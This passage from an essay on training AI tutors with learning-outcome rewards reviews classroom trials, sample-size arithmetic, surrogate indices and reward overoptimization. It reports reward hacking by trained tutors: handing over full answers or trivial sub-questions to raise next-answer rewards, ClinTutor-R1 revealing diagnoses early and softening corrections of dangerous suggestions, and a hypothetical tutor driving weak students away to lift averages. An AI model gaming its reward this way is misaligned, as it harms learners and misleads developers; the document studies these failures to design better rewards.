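Three weeks after the tutor's hint, Lena takes her paper test without the tutor. Her score is a closer measure of what the school wants to know than a click, an answer in the chat or a teacher's edit, and it can contradict all three.

### Better practice, worse exams

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found such a contradiction in a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The trial ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, students practised with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without help. During practice, one group also had GPT Base, a plain GPT-4 chatbot told to act as a mathematics tutor, and another had GPT Tutor, which used teachers'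 input and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had no chatbot.

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice than the third group, which had no chatbot, but 17% lower on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher than the third group in practice and about the same on the exam. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch" and then struggled without it.

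Practice scores correctly ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, but they would have misled a school choosing between GPT Base and the textbook. GPT Tutor produced the largest gain in practice scores and had no effect on exam scores. Students took the exam unaided right after practice, so the trial didn't measure what they remembered weeks later.

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for the same reversal in ordinary use of ALEKS, a mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. ALEKS added no AI tutor in this period, but students could open a chatbot in another window. The researchers compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which students have to solve by moving things on the screen. Pandemic disruption or weaker schooling should have affected both kinds of problem.

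In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graphing problems. It fell by 31% among high-school students and did not measurably change among fifth-graders. The researchers used a placement test from more than 400 colleges to check whether students also learned less. Students usually take the test once at home, practise in ALEKS and then retake it, some under supervision. An algorithm chooses most of the questions to suit the student, but one in 30 is random, and the researchers analysed only those.

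Relative to graphing problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% on supervised retakes and rose by 85% on unsupervised ones. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports the supervised decline as a drop from about 80% correct to about 60%, with no decline on graphing problems. That drop is larger than the odds estimate implies. A 25% fall in odds would take 80% only to 75%, or to 69% at the pessimistic end of the 95% interval. The 60% is a raw average, while the odds estimate adjusts for differences between questions and between quarters. The odds estimate is therefore safer to rely on, though it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.037).

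Rismanchian and colleagues infer that students used chatbots because the changes appeared in problems that are easy to paste, grew steadily after ChatGPT's release and reversed under supervision. They did not observe any student using one. The practice times and the placement scores come from different groups of students, so the researchers can't trace one student from a copied answer to a failed test question. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would make students better at word problems at home and worse at them in a testing centre.

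This is worrying for developers because homework results, which are plentiful, improved while the scarcer test results got worse. A tutor launched in 2023 and rewarded for correct answers to word problems at home would have seen its reward rise every year, regardless of what it taught. Knowledge tracing would also have overestimated students' skills by treating a chatbot's answers as their own.

### Trials that complicate the picture

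For *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) preregistered a prediction that was roughly that a tutor should hold back as much as it can. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes with an excerpt from an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another also had a GPT-4 tutor from the start, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading alone. Everyone then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor, and was paid for correct answers.

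Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations above the text-only group. Those who had to wait for it scored 0.13 above that group, which could be chance. The gap of 0.21 between the two tutor groups is also uncertain (p = 0.066), but it is in the opposite direction from the prediction. The way students used the tutor may explain this. In the chat logs, students with free access began using it gradually as they read, while those who had waited sent a burst of long prompts as soon as it appeared. The test came immediately after the study period. The restriction only delayed access, so the trial did not compare hints with answers.

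In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes learning about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and writing an essay on it, either with or without permission to use AI. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the others on a short unaided test straight afterwards and 5.1 points higher a week later, so about three-quarters of the gain remained.

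Whether the gains lasted seems to have depended on how students used the chatbot. About half of the users mainly asked it to explain things, and their test gains lasted. About a third had it write for them. Their essays were better in the first session, but the improvement disappeared when they wrote without AI a week later. Students chose how to use the chatbot, though, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

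In a Munich programming experiment, withholding solutions made no measurable difference to what students understood. Patrick Bassner and colleagues gave 275 students a programming task with either a tutor that offered only hints, unrestricted ChatGPT, or ordinary web resources. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) reports that both AI groups wrote better programs than the web group but understood the concepts no better. The hint tutor also increased students' motivation, which could matter over a whole course.

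The largest of these trials, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), varied both the help students received and the rules for practice. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee practised mathematics for one class period and took a short test about a week later. Half had an AI tutor that led them through their mistakes without giving direct answers. Separately, half had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, a rule known as mastery practice.

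Under the mastery rule, students attempted 4.6 more questions in the first exercise, got 1.2 more of them right, and were 29 percentage points more likely to reach three correct in a row, but they showed no clear benefit a week later. Students with the AI tutor completed about one question fewer and spent longer on each, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. Among students under the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the later question that matched the first exercise. This result is only marginally significant, and FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* reports that the advantage did not extend to harder problems.

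A reward for reaching three correct answers in a row would therefore have favoured a rule that had no measurable effect on later scores, while a reward for recovering from mistakes would have favoured the tutor that may have helped a little. Some early signals are more misleading than others, and only the later test could show which of these two to prefer.

### A penalty for giving answers

Many of the rewards described so far include a penalty for revealing the answer. These trials give that penalty some support, though less than the Turkish result suggests on its own. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways: it withheld answers and had teachers' input about the problems, so the trial can't isolate the effect of withholding answers. In Munich, where one chatbot withheld solutions and the other did not, students understood the material equally well.

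The tasks also differed. The students in Turkey were supposed to learn by solving practice problems, so a chatbot that solved the problems did the work they were meant to learn from. The students in Berlin were reading about economics, and a direct answer to a question about the text still left them plenty to think about. A classifier trained to spot "giving the answer" could easily penalize an explanation of how carbon capture works, even though that explanation doesn't solve an exercise either.

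A tutor can also avoid such a penalty by replying to everything with "What do you think?", which never reveals an answer but never helps anyone. The penalty needs to apply only when the tutor carries out a step that the student was asked to do and hasn't yet tried. It also needs to be paired with a reward that goes up only when students learn. That reward could be based on whether students correctly answer a question on the same skill, without help, some days later, if a developer could collect enough of these answers.

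### Why test scores are hard to train on

The delay also means that the tutor may change before the test score arrives. Chang and colleagues updated their tutor's choice of prompts every day. On that schedule, the tutor that receives Lena's test score as a reward would be 21 versions later than the one that gave her the hint.

Some students never produce a score, such as those in the Dutch trial who skipped the exercises after the chat. Even a well-run course loses many students. Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 1,047 Taipei high-school students in a five-month Python course and analysed 770, excluding those who had dropped out, were suspected of cheating or had followed a different version of the course. Such losses can raise a tutor's average score. Suppose 90 students would average 70 points and ten struggling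 students would average 30. The class average would be 66, but it would rise to 70 if the tutor frustrated the ten so much that they left before the test.

The tutor is also only one influence on a year-end score, and often a small one. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in which the median student messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made mistakes.

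Credit assignment is the last difficulty. If Lena works through fifty problems with the tutor before the test, and each takes six replies, 300 replies share one score. Giving them all the same credit rewards a confusing hint as much as a good one whenever the student does well. With enough students, the confusing hint should turn up more often before low scores, and a standard formula gives the number of students needed.

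Suppose a developer randomly divides students into two equal groups, gives each a different tutor, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Each group needs

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

students. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because $d$ is squared, an effect one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many students.

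| True difference $d$ | Students per group | Chance that one student with the better tutor outscores one with the worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 55.6% |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 52.8% |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 51.4% |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 50.6% |

A whole tutoring system might well make a difference of 0.1 or 0.2. Detecting the Berlin gap of 0.21 would ordinarily take about 360 students per group. Fischer and colleagues had 102 and 120, which helps to explain their borderline result, even though they adjusted for an earlier test. Rewording a single hint, which is one reply among 300, would probably make a difference of 0.02 at most.

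Adjusting for earlier scores that correlate at 0.7 with the later test reduces the number of students required by about half. Assigning whole classes instead of individual students increases the number required by a factor of 4.6 if each class has 25 students and 15% of the variation lies between classes.

Training doesn't require each comparison to be significant, because errors partly cancel over many preference pairs. But the last column of the table shows how weak each label would be. Suppose we made 9,662 pairs, as many as Scarlatos and colleagues used, by giving each of two similar students a different reply and preferring the reply whose student did better on the test. With a true difference of 0.02, about 4,885 labels would be right and 4,777 wrong, a margin that random labeling could easily produce.

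### Sixty years of choosing the next exercise

Researchers have been trying to train teaching machines on students' results since the 1960s, mostly to choose what to show a student next. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2019) tell the history in *Where's the Reward?*. Richard Smallwood tested such a machine on students for his 1962 dissertation. Ten years later, the Stanford psychologist Richard Atkinson used the method to teach German vocabulary.

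Atkinson's model assumed that each word was unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. The program scored one point for every permanently learned word, as measured by a delayed test, when the temporarily learned words would have been forgotten. It always chose the word most likely to become permanently learned if the student practised it next. Compared with students who got the words in random order, students taught this way did 108% better and students who chose their own words did 53% better. The method suits vocabulary because learning the word for "chair" has little effect on learning the word for "table", so the program can treat each word as a separate small experiment and repeat it with every student.

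Doroudi and colleagues found 41 experiments that compared a policy learned from student data with another way of ordering activities. In 21, the learned policy beat all the alternatives on at least one measure, usually a test score or the time to mastery. There was no significant difference in ten, and an alternative did better in one. In most of the rest, the results were mixed or the learned policy helped only the weaker students.

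Learned policies succeeded most often in teaching vocabulary and similar paired items, where they beat the alternatives in 11 of 14 studies. When the program chose between kinds of activity, such as a worked example or a problem to solve, they won outright in four of ten studies and helped weaker students in four more. No study found a clear win where topics built on one another, as in school mathematics. Only three of the 15 classroom studies found a clear win.

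From this pattern, Doroudi and colleagues draw several conditions under which the method has helped:

- The program chose among few options.
- Its model of the student came from psychological research, for example on forgetting.
- There was already evidence that order matters for that kind of material.
- The material was new to the students.
- The researchers had tested the policy against several models of learning before trying it on anyone.

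They also give a less flattering explanation, that the policies were often compared with weak alternatives. Of the studies that found a benefit, 71% compared the policy only with random order or with other policies that had never been shown to work. The figure was 35% for studies that found no benefit.

The third condition is relevant to the penalty for giving answers. Beginners tend to learn more from studying worked solutions, while more advanced students tend to learn more from solving problems themselves. A tutor that is never allowed to show a solution can't use the method that tends to work better for beginners.

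Their own experiment, with 220 fourth- and fifth-graders learning fractions, shows that models that are accurate for one order of problems can be wrong about another. The researchers used data from more than 1,000 earlier pupils to build several models of how pupils learn. Most of the models predicted that a new policy, which gave the quickest problems first and skipped skills already mastered, would raise scores by at least one point on a 16-point test. Pupils under the new policy averaged 7.97, and the others averaged 8.12. The problems had looked quick because earlier pupils had met them after plenty of practice, and they took much longer when they came first.

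A tutor that writes its own replies meets few of the conditions. It has unlimited options at every turn, and it usually teaches subjects in which topics build on one another. Training only the choice of exercises, and not the chatbot, has produced more promising results. In *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, Bassen and colleagues used a real test in the reward, which depended on how much students' scores improved from before the course to after it. They report that their program compared well with two other strategies when they considered learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together.

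Chung and colleagues used the later test as a check rather than as a reward. All their students had the same chatbot, and the program chose only the difficulty of the next problem, from four levels. It based this choice on early signals, including how many serious attempts a student had made and whether the student asked the chatbot questions to understand the material or to get answers. After five months, students given these adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a supervised written exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence.

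Other systems do not use a later test. The reward in *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) is zero for a failed exercise and grows with the difficulty of a solved one. This removes the incentive to set trivial questions, though the paper describes the reward as a way to keep students at the edge of their ability rather than a direct measure of learning. The reward in *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) includes a bonus for completing a task and a small penalty for every moment it takes. A penalty for time looks risky, because faster work was associated with weaker knowledge in the ALEKS results, and the more helpful tutor in the Tennessee trial slowed students down.

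### Predicting the late result from early signals

If the test comes too late and too seldom, a developer can try to predict it. Economists face the same problem with job training, whose effect on employment takes years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into one prediction of the late one:

$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\; X = x\,]$$

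Here $Y$ is the late outcome, $S$ is the set of early signals (the surrogates), and $X$ is what the developer knew about the student beforehand. To evaluate a new tutor, the developer first uses data from past students to fit a formula that predicts later test scores from early signals. The developer then randomly assigns new students to the old or the new tutor and records only their early signals. The difference between the two groups' average predicted scores is the estimated effect on the later test, weeks before these students take it.

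Suppose that past students who gave one standard deviation more correct answers in the chat scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on the later test, and that each standard deviation of exercises finished went with another 0.10 (invented numbers). If a new tutor raises correct answers by 0.4 standard deviations and exercises finished by 0.2, the predicted effect on the later test is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.2, or 0.12 standard deviations.

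This works only under an assumption that Athey and colleagues call surrogacy. Once we know a student's early signals and background, knowing which tutor she had must not improve our prediction of her later score. The tutor's whole effect on that score has to pass through the signals.

A new tutor can easily make the index inaccurate. Lena chose the operation herself before typing 1/8. Most past students who typed 1/8 had done the same, so the formula was fitted to treat this answer as a sign of a good test score. The new tutor tells students to multiply. More of them then type 1/8, but they haven't practised choosing the operation, which they will have to do on the test. A student can therefore have the same record as Lena and still be likely to score lower. The index would show a gain of 0.12 when the real effect was zero or worse.

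The early data would not show that anything was wrong. Athey and colleagues point out that surrogacy can't be checked in an experiment with no late outcomes. But a developer can add signals that would differ between the two students, such as the result of one problem at the end of the session that each student works on without help, choosing which operation to use.

The method also assumes that signals predict test scores as well for new students as they did for past ones. ALEKS shows how this assumption can fail even when the tutor stays the same. A formula fitted in 2021 would have reflected how well correct answers at home predicted test scores before ChatGPT. By 2025, it would have overrated students who pasted word problems into a chatbot.

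Hidden causes are a third weakness. Motivated students use a tutor more and also learn more, so the formula may attribute learning to use when motivation caused it. A version that sends more reminders could then raise both use and the index without improving learning. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme case, the surrogate paradox, in which early engagement rises and the long-term outcome falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a variant of the method for data with such hidden causes.

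Where its assumptions hold reasonably well, the index greatly reduces the time and number of people a test needs. Athey and colleagues tested it on a Californian job-training programme by setting aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicting them with a formula fitted at three other sites. Six quarters of early data were enough to come close to the effect measured over nine years. The standard errors were also 35% smaller, a reduction that would otherwise require about 2.4 times as many people. In a setting closer to software, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compares decisions at Netflix based on the index with those based on long-term results, and concludes that being able to run more and shorter experiments outweighs the loss of reliability.

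Many companies use a cruder method, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes as the "autosurrogate". To estimate the long-run effect, they take the short-run effect on one metric and perhaps multiply it by a conversion factor. In the Turkish trial, the factor for converting practice gains into exam gains would have had to be about zero for GPT Tutor and negative for GPT Base.

Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a "library" of indices, each checked against real long-term results in several studies. Tutoring would benefit from one. A developer with a few schools willing to set a supervised test every term could compare the index with the actual scores and refit it whenever they begin to differ noticeably. Until then, the index is better for choosing between two finished versions of a tutor than for rewarding single replies, because training would favor any reply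 that raises the prediction, including replies like "multiply" that break the assumption behind the index.

### Questions the tutor has not rehearsed

Even a real test can become a poor training target. If every problem on Lena's test with the word "half" called for multiplication, a tutor could raise scores by teaching students to multiply whenever they see "half". They would then fail the other problem about Jo and Mo, in which Mo runs half a kilometre farther. Teachers call this teaching to the test, and a tutor trained on the scores would do it without anyone planning it. Setting both problems side by side, as Rohrer and Hartwig did, means students can't get both right by using the shortcut.

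The trials suggest that a test should also include harder problems, continue past the first session, and prevent outside help. The AI tutor studied by Oreopoulos and colleagues would have looked better if they had asked only about the first exercise and left out harder problems. If Contractor and Reyes had stopped after the first session, they would have counted better essays as a benefit for students who had let the chatbot write. On the ALEKS placement test, results for the same kind of question pointed in opposite directions depending on whether students were supervised, so an "unaided" test has to be supervised, or at least taken on paper in a classroom.

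Supervision costs money, and Rismanchian and colleagues warn that requiring it everywhere would burden poorly funded schools most. Short questions spread over the term would be cheaper than more exams. A teacher could begin a lesson with one problem on paper, drawn at random from a large bank and covering material from three weeks earlier. Trying to recall old material also helps students remember it.

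One question per student is a coarse measure. If about half the students get it right, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes roughly 4,400 students per group. The Tennessee study had about 1,500 in each combination of tutor and rule, which may be why its result was only marginally significant. Asking ten such questions over a term would considerably reduce the number of students needed, though not to a tenth, because a student who knows one answer is likely to know others.

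The question bank has to be big enough that a tutor can't raise its reward by drilling students on particular questions, and the developer needs to keep some of the questions out of training. Students' scores should rise on the questions used for the reward. If the tutor has taught them fractions rather than just how to answer those questions, their scores will rise on the held-out questions too.

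## What training does to an imperfect reward

A developer who has later test scores for past students can check which early signals predict them. Suppose correct next answers do. Training the tutor to get more correct next answers from students can still lower their test scores, even if the developer analysed the records correctly.

### How a good predictor becomes a bad target

Suppose a tutor responds to mistakes like Lena's with a hint, an easy sub-question or the full answer. Half the students are stronger and half are weaker. The table gives their chances of getting the next answer right and of solving a similar problem on a later test. All numbers are invented.

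| Reply | Share of replies | Next answer right: stronger, weaker | Next answer right: all | Later problem right: stronger, weaker | Later problem right: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 60% | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Easy sub-question | 30% | 0.95, 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Full answer | 10% | 1.00, 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.35 |

In these records, students who got the next answer right solved the later problem 60% of the time, compared with 43% for students who got it wrong. (This assumes the two results are independent for students of the same strength who received the same reply.) The signal predicts learning only because stronger students do better on both questions. Training changes the replies but not the mix of students, and the replies that lead to the most correct next answers lead to the fewest correct answers on the test.

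Under the rule behind DPO, training multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reply's reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reward is the success rate on the student's next answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the full answer's reward is 0.40 higher than the hint's, so training multiplies the odds of a full answer over a hint by $e^{4}$, or about 55. The tutor, which gave six hints for every full answer before training, now gives about nine full answers for every hint.

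| Version of the tutor | Hint | Easy sub-question | Full answer | Next answer right | Later problem right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Trained on next answers | 6% | 38% | 56% | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| The same, with 0.5 subtracted for a full answer | 14% | 85% | 1% | 0.77 | 0.51 |

Average reward rises from 0.67 to 0.87 while later success falls from 0.55 to 0.42. Repeating the original check would not reveal the problem, because the signal still predicts learning in the new records. Students who get the next answer right solve the later problem 44% of the time, against 30% for the others.

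The developer might notice all the full answers and subtract 0.5 from the reward for each one. The tutor then moves to easy sub-questions, and later success recovers only to 0.51. Banning full answers would also leave it at 0.51, because a sub-question still earns a higher reward than a hint. Scarlatos and colleagues trained a tutor on predicted next answers, and it also moved toward smaller tasks.

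### Too much of a useful reward

In this example, training does harm from the start because the reward ranks the three replies in the wrong order. But many rewards correctly give poor replies low scores and misrank mainly the good ones, so training helps for a while before it starts to hurt.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the point at which further training on an imperfect reward starts to make a model worse. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimized a language model against the smaller models' scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores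 kept rising.

Gao and colleagues described the gold score's gain with two formulas. Both use $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tuned model and the starting one:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest score. With this method, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls back to zero at $d = a/b$, twice that distance.

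Random error in the reward explains only part of this. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, a high-scoring reply is partly good and partly lucky. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a reply that scores two points above average is really one point better. The score overstates the improvement, but more optimization would still bring some real gain. Since the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must also go wrong. The example of Lena's tutor shows one possibility, an error that consistently favours one kind of reply.

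More data moved the peak higher, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. This is worrying for a single course, which may not produce that many. The Stanford homework model trained on an average of 1,408 examples per round, but the threshold may not apply to it because it covered one subject and used DPO.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for reply length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far to let the model move given the number of comparisons behind the reward, a question relevant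 to developers with few records.

### Shortcuts in a clinical tutor

In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe two such shortcuts that appeared while they were training a tutor for medical students. The tutor leads a simulated group through a case and should help the students reach the diagnosis themselves. In early experiments, the researchers rewarded the tutor when the group ended with the correct diagnosis, and it began to reveal the diagnosis early. When they rewarded friendliness instead, it softened or avoided its corrections, even when a student suggested something dangerous. The GPT-4o update had a similar fault, but a medical student could repeat the uncorrected mistake with a patient. He and colleagues do not report how often either behaviour occurred.

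Their final reward adds up scores for several qualities, including whether the tutor asks an open question and whether it analyses each student's reasoning. If a reply contains a medical error, unsafe advice or a broken format, a veto sets the reward to −15, whatever the other scores are. The veto applied to 8–12% of replies early in training and to fewer than 2% later.

When He and colleagues trained a version without the veto, its score for medical professionalism and safety, as judged by GPT-4.1, dropped from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10. Its score for teaching strategy fell only from 8.33 to 8.30. A developer who looked only at the teaching score would have missed the drop in professionalism and safety.

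The tutor also received high ratings for its conversations from 200 medical students who tried it. The students took no later test, so the study can't show whether the veto or the rest of the reward helped anyone learn.

### Solving the problem or teaching the student

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues made the conflict adjustable. Their tutor, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, talked to a simulated student about a mathematics problem. The student then tried the problem several times, with the conversation still in view. The reward was

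$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\text{ped}})$$

where $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of correct attempts and $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if the judges accept the teaching and 0 if they do not. The judges were prompts to another language model, which checked whether the tutor had leaked the solution and whether it had been helpful. A rejected conversation therefore lost $\lambda$ points. In a stricter variant, a rejected conversation scored $-\lambda$ even if the student had solved the problem.

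Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the results on 500 new problems, with a judge from a different family of models.

| Training | Rise in the student's success rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
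| Stricter variant, λ = 1 | 12.6 | 5.3% |

With no penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in nine conversations out of ten. A modest penalty removed most of the leaks but lowered the tutor's score by about five points. The tutor at $\lambda = 1$ leaked more than the one at 0.75 and helped slightly less, so small differences between neighbouring rows probably mean little.

Tutors with a low penalty also used smaller shortcuts, such as asking the student to work out 2 + 3 when only that sum remained. These are the easy sub-questions of the worked example, and the tutors asked them even when instructed not to.

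The table may overstate how much good teaching reduces the student model's success. The student can copy a leaked answer, and each copied answer counts as a success. Part of the drop from 36.2 to 21.2 points therefore comes from less copying.

### Asking the student a new problem

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), two of whom belong to the same group, try to remove that flaw. They test the simulated student on a different problem with the same structure, such as one with new numbers or a new story. They also hide the tutor's messages, leaving only the student's side of the conversation. The reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves. A student whose success rate on the new problem rises from 40% to 55% has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, for a reward of 0.25.

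A tutor trained on this test handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, although one would expect the test to make giving answers pointless. Adding penalties for false statements and for handing over the solution cut the rate to 31%, while the student's gain was about the same, at 0.25 with the penalties and 0.23 without. Macina and colleagues explain that their simulated student improved about as much whether it worked out the solution or copied it.

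In the formula for the worked example, training multiplies the probabilities of two replies by the same factor when they earn the same reward, so their relative odds don't change. A model that starts with a habit of giving answers will therefore keep it if giving answers earns the same reward as other replies. Real students' results might lower the reward for giving answers, since students in Turkey who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on the exam. A simulated student can't provide that signal if having its work done for it doesn't hurt its results.

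The new reward also had a side effect. In the largest tutor, with 27 billion weights, requests for students to justify their reasoning rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves, while requests to work independently fell to zero. Teachers use independent work to withdraw support gradually. The benefits appear over many problems, but each training conversation covered only one.

Macina and colleagues ran each comparison only once, on their smallest model, so the exact percentages may not hold. They also tested the tutor from the 2025 study with a new judge, which counted a solution as given away even if the tutor left the student a trivial last step. By this measure, the tutor gave away the solution in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for the untuned model. The 2025 study's rates of 5% to 25% for penalized tutors therefore depend heavily on who judges whether a solution was given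 away, and how.

### What simulated students get wrong

Both projects used simulated students because reinforcement learning needs a huge number of conversations. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had 10,000 training problems and generated eight conversations for each one they used. Researchers can also return a simulated student to the same point in a conversation and try a different hint, whereas Lena would remember the first one.

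Developers usually make a simulated student by prompting a general model to behave like a learner. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how closely simulated students match real ones, using about 1,900 mathematics conversations between pupils and human tutors on the Eedi platform. At each turn, a model read the conversation so far and predicted the pupil's next message, and the researchers compared the prediction with what the pupil actually wrote.

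The prompted models wrote longer and more polished messages than real pupils. Pupils averaged 4.1 words per message, while GPT-4.1, given an example conversation to follow, averaged 10.9. Where one pupil wrote "yes", a prompted model wrote a polite, fully punctuated sentence. The models also answered correctly and asked for information too often, and went off topic too rarely.

Mistakes were the hardest part to copy. When the real pupil had made an error, GPT-4.1 made the same one 2.2% of the time. Further training on real conversations raised this to between 5% and 8%, depending on the model and method. Even a model given a summary of how the pupil would behave in that conversation reproduced the error only 19% of the time. A simulated Lena would therefore rarely type 3/4, and a tutor practising on her would rarely have to deal with that misreading.

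Training simulated students on real conversations improved their style and their mix of questions, answers and small talk. But the trained students were all rather alike, while some real students wrote at length and others sounded helpless throughout. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend that developers test any tutor built with simulated students in a randomized comparison with real students before releasing it widely.

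Several of these errors make a tutor look better than it is. Adak and colleagues list others, including simulated students that only imitate confusion and judges that share the simulator's biases. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulator is valid only if its developer specifies what the learner knows and how that knowledge changes. In its 2026 study, Dinucu-Jianu's group used a weak model with no persona, so the mistakes were not acted, but they were still a language model's mistakes rather than a child's.

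### Simulators built from real records

*StudentSim* simulates individual students using their records. One student rarely leaves enough data to train a model, so the researchers first trained a shared simulator on data from many students in the same subject. They then adapted a copy to each of 60 students: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students.

*StudentSim* measures how well a simulator matches what the student did without help (fidelity) and how often it reaches the correct answer after reading a tutor's guidance (responsiveness). In chess, the individual simulators predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 with the player's history in its prompt. After guidance, they found the right move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. In mathematics, their lead in fidelity was small, at 64% to 61%.

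There is some reason to doubt the 91% figure. A language model wrote the guidance for the chess records, and a chess engine supplied the move the student was supposed to find. No record shows what the player would have done after reading the advice. The simulator therefore learned to imitate a student who is helped by guidance. This is convenient for training, but whether the guidance helps is one of the things a developer would want to find out.

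The researchers then trained their chess tutor with the shared simulator as the student, rewarding the tutor when the simulator made better moves. Eight competitive players rated the tutors' comments without knowing which tutor had written which.

| Tutor's training | Comments without a misleading error | Guidance, out of 5 | Fit to the student, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
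| Reward from GPT-5.4 playing the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Reward from *StudentSim* | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Reinforcement learning with GPT-5.4 as the student made the tutor slightly less accurate. GPT-5.4 may have corrected itself even after confused explanations, in which case the tutor earned no extra reward for explaining clearly.

However, the comparison does not isolate the simulator's effect. The *StudentSim* reward also included checks for teaching style and for comments that misdescribed the board, which the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. The second check alone could explain much of the gain in accuracy. The study did not test whether chess players learned from the tutors, so the ratings have the usual limits of expert judgement.

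*TeachLM* uses records of real tutoring but no reward. Its developers, at the tutoring company Polygence and Stanford University, drew on more than 100,000 hours of one-to-one sessions in which students worked on projects with expert tutors. They trained one model to imitate the tutors and another to imitate the students, then generated conversations between the two.

The model trained to imitate real students was more lifelike than a prompted one. A prompted student wrote 66 words per turn when talking to GPT-4, while real students wrote about 26, and training moved the model closer to the real figure. In tests with this simulated student, the student's share of the talking was about twice as large with the tuned tutor as with an untuned model, and the conversations had 50% more turns.

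A model trained by imitation has no score to exploit, but it can still copy a tutor's bad habits. The developers knew when they chose their measures that a few rules in a prompt could satisfy them. *TeachLM* therefore calls the measures proxies and warns that a model optimized for them alone might not teach well. Its authors had not tested whether the tutor's students learned more.

### Drift over repeated updates

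Because each version's conversations supply the data for the next, small changes can add up.

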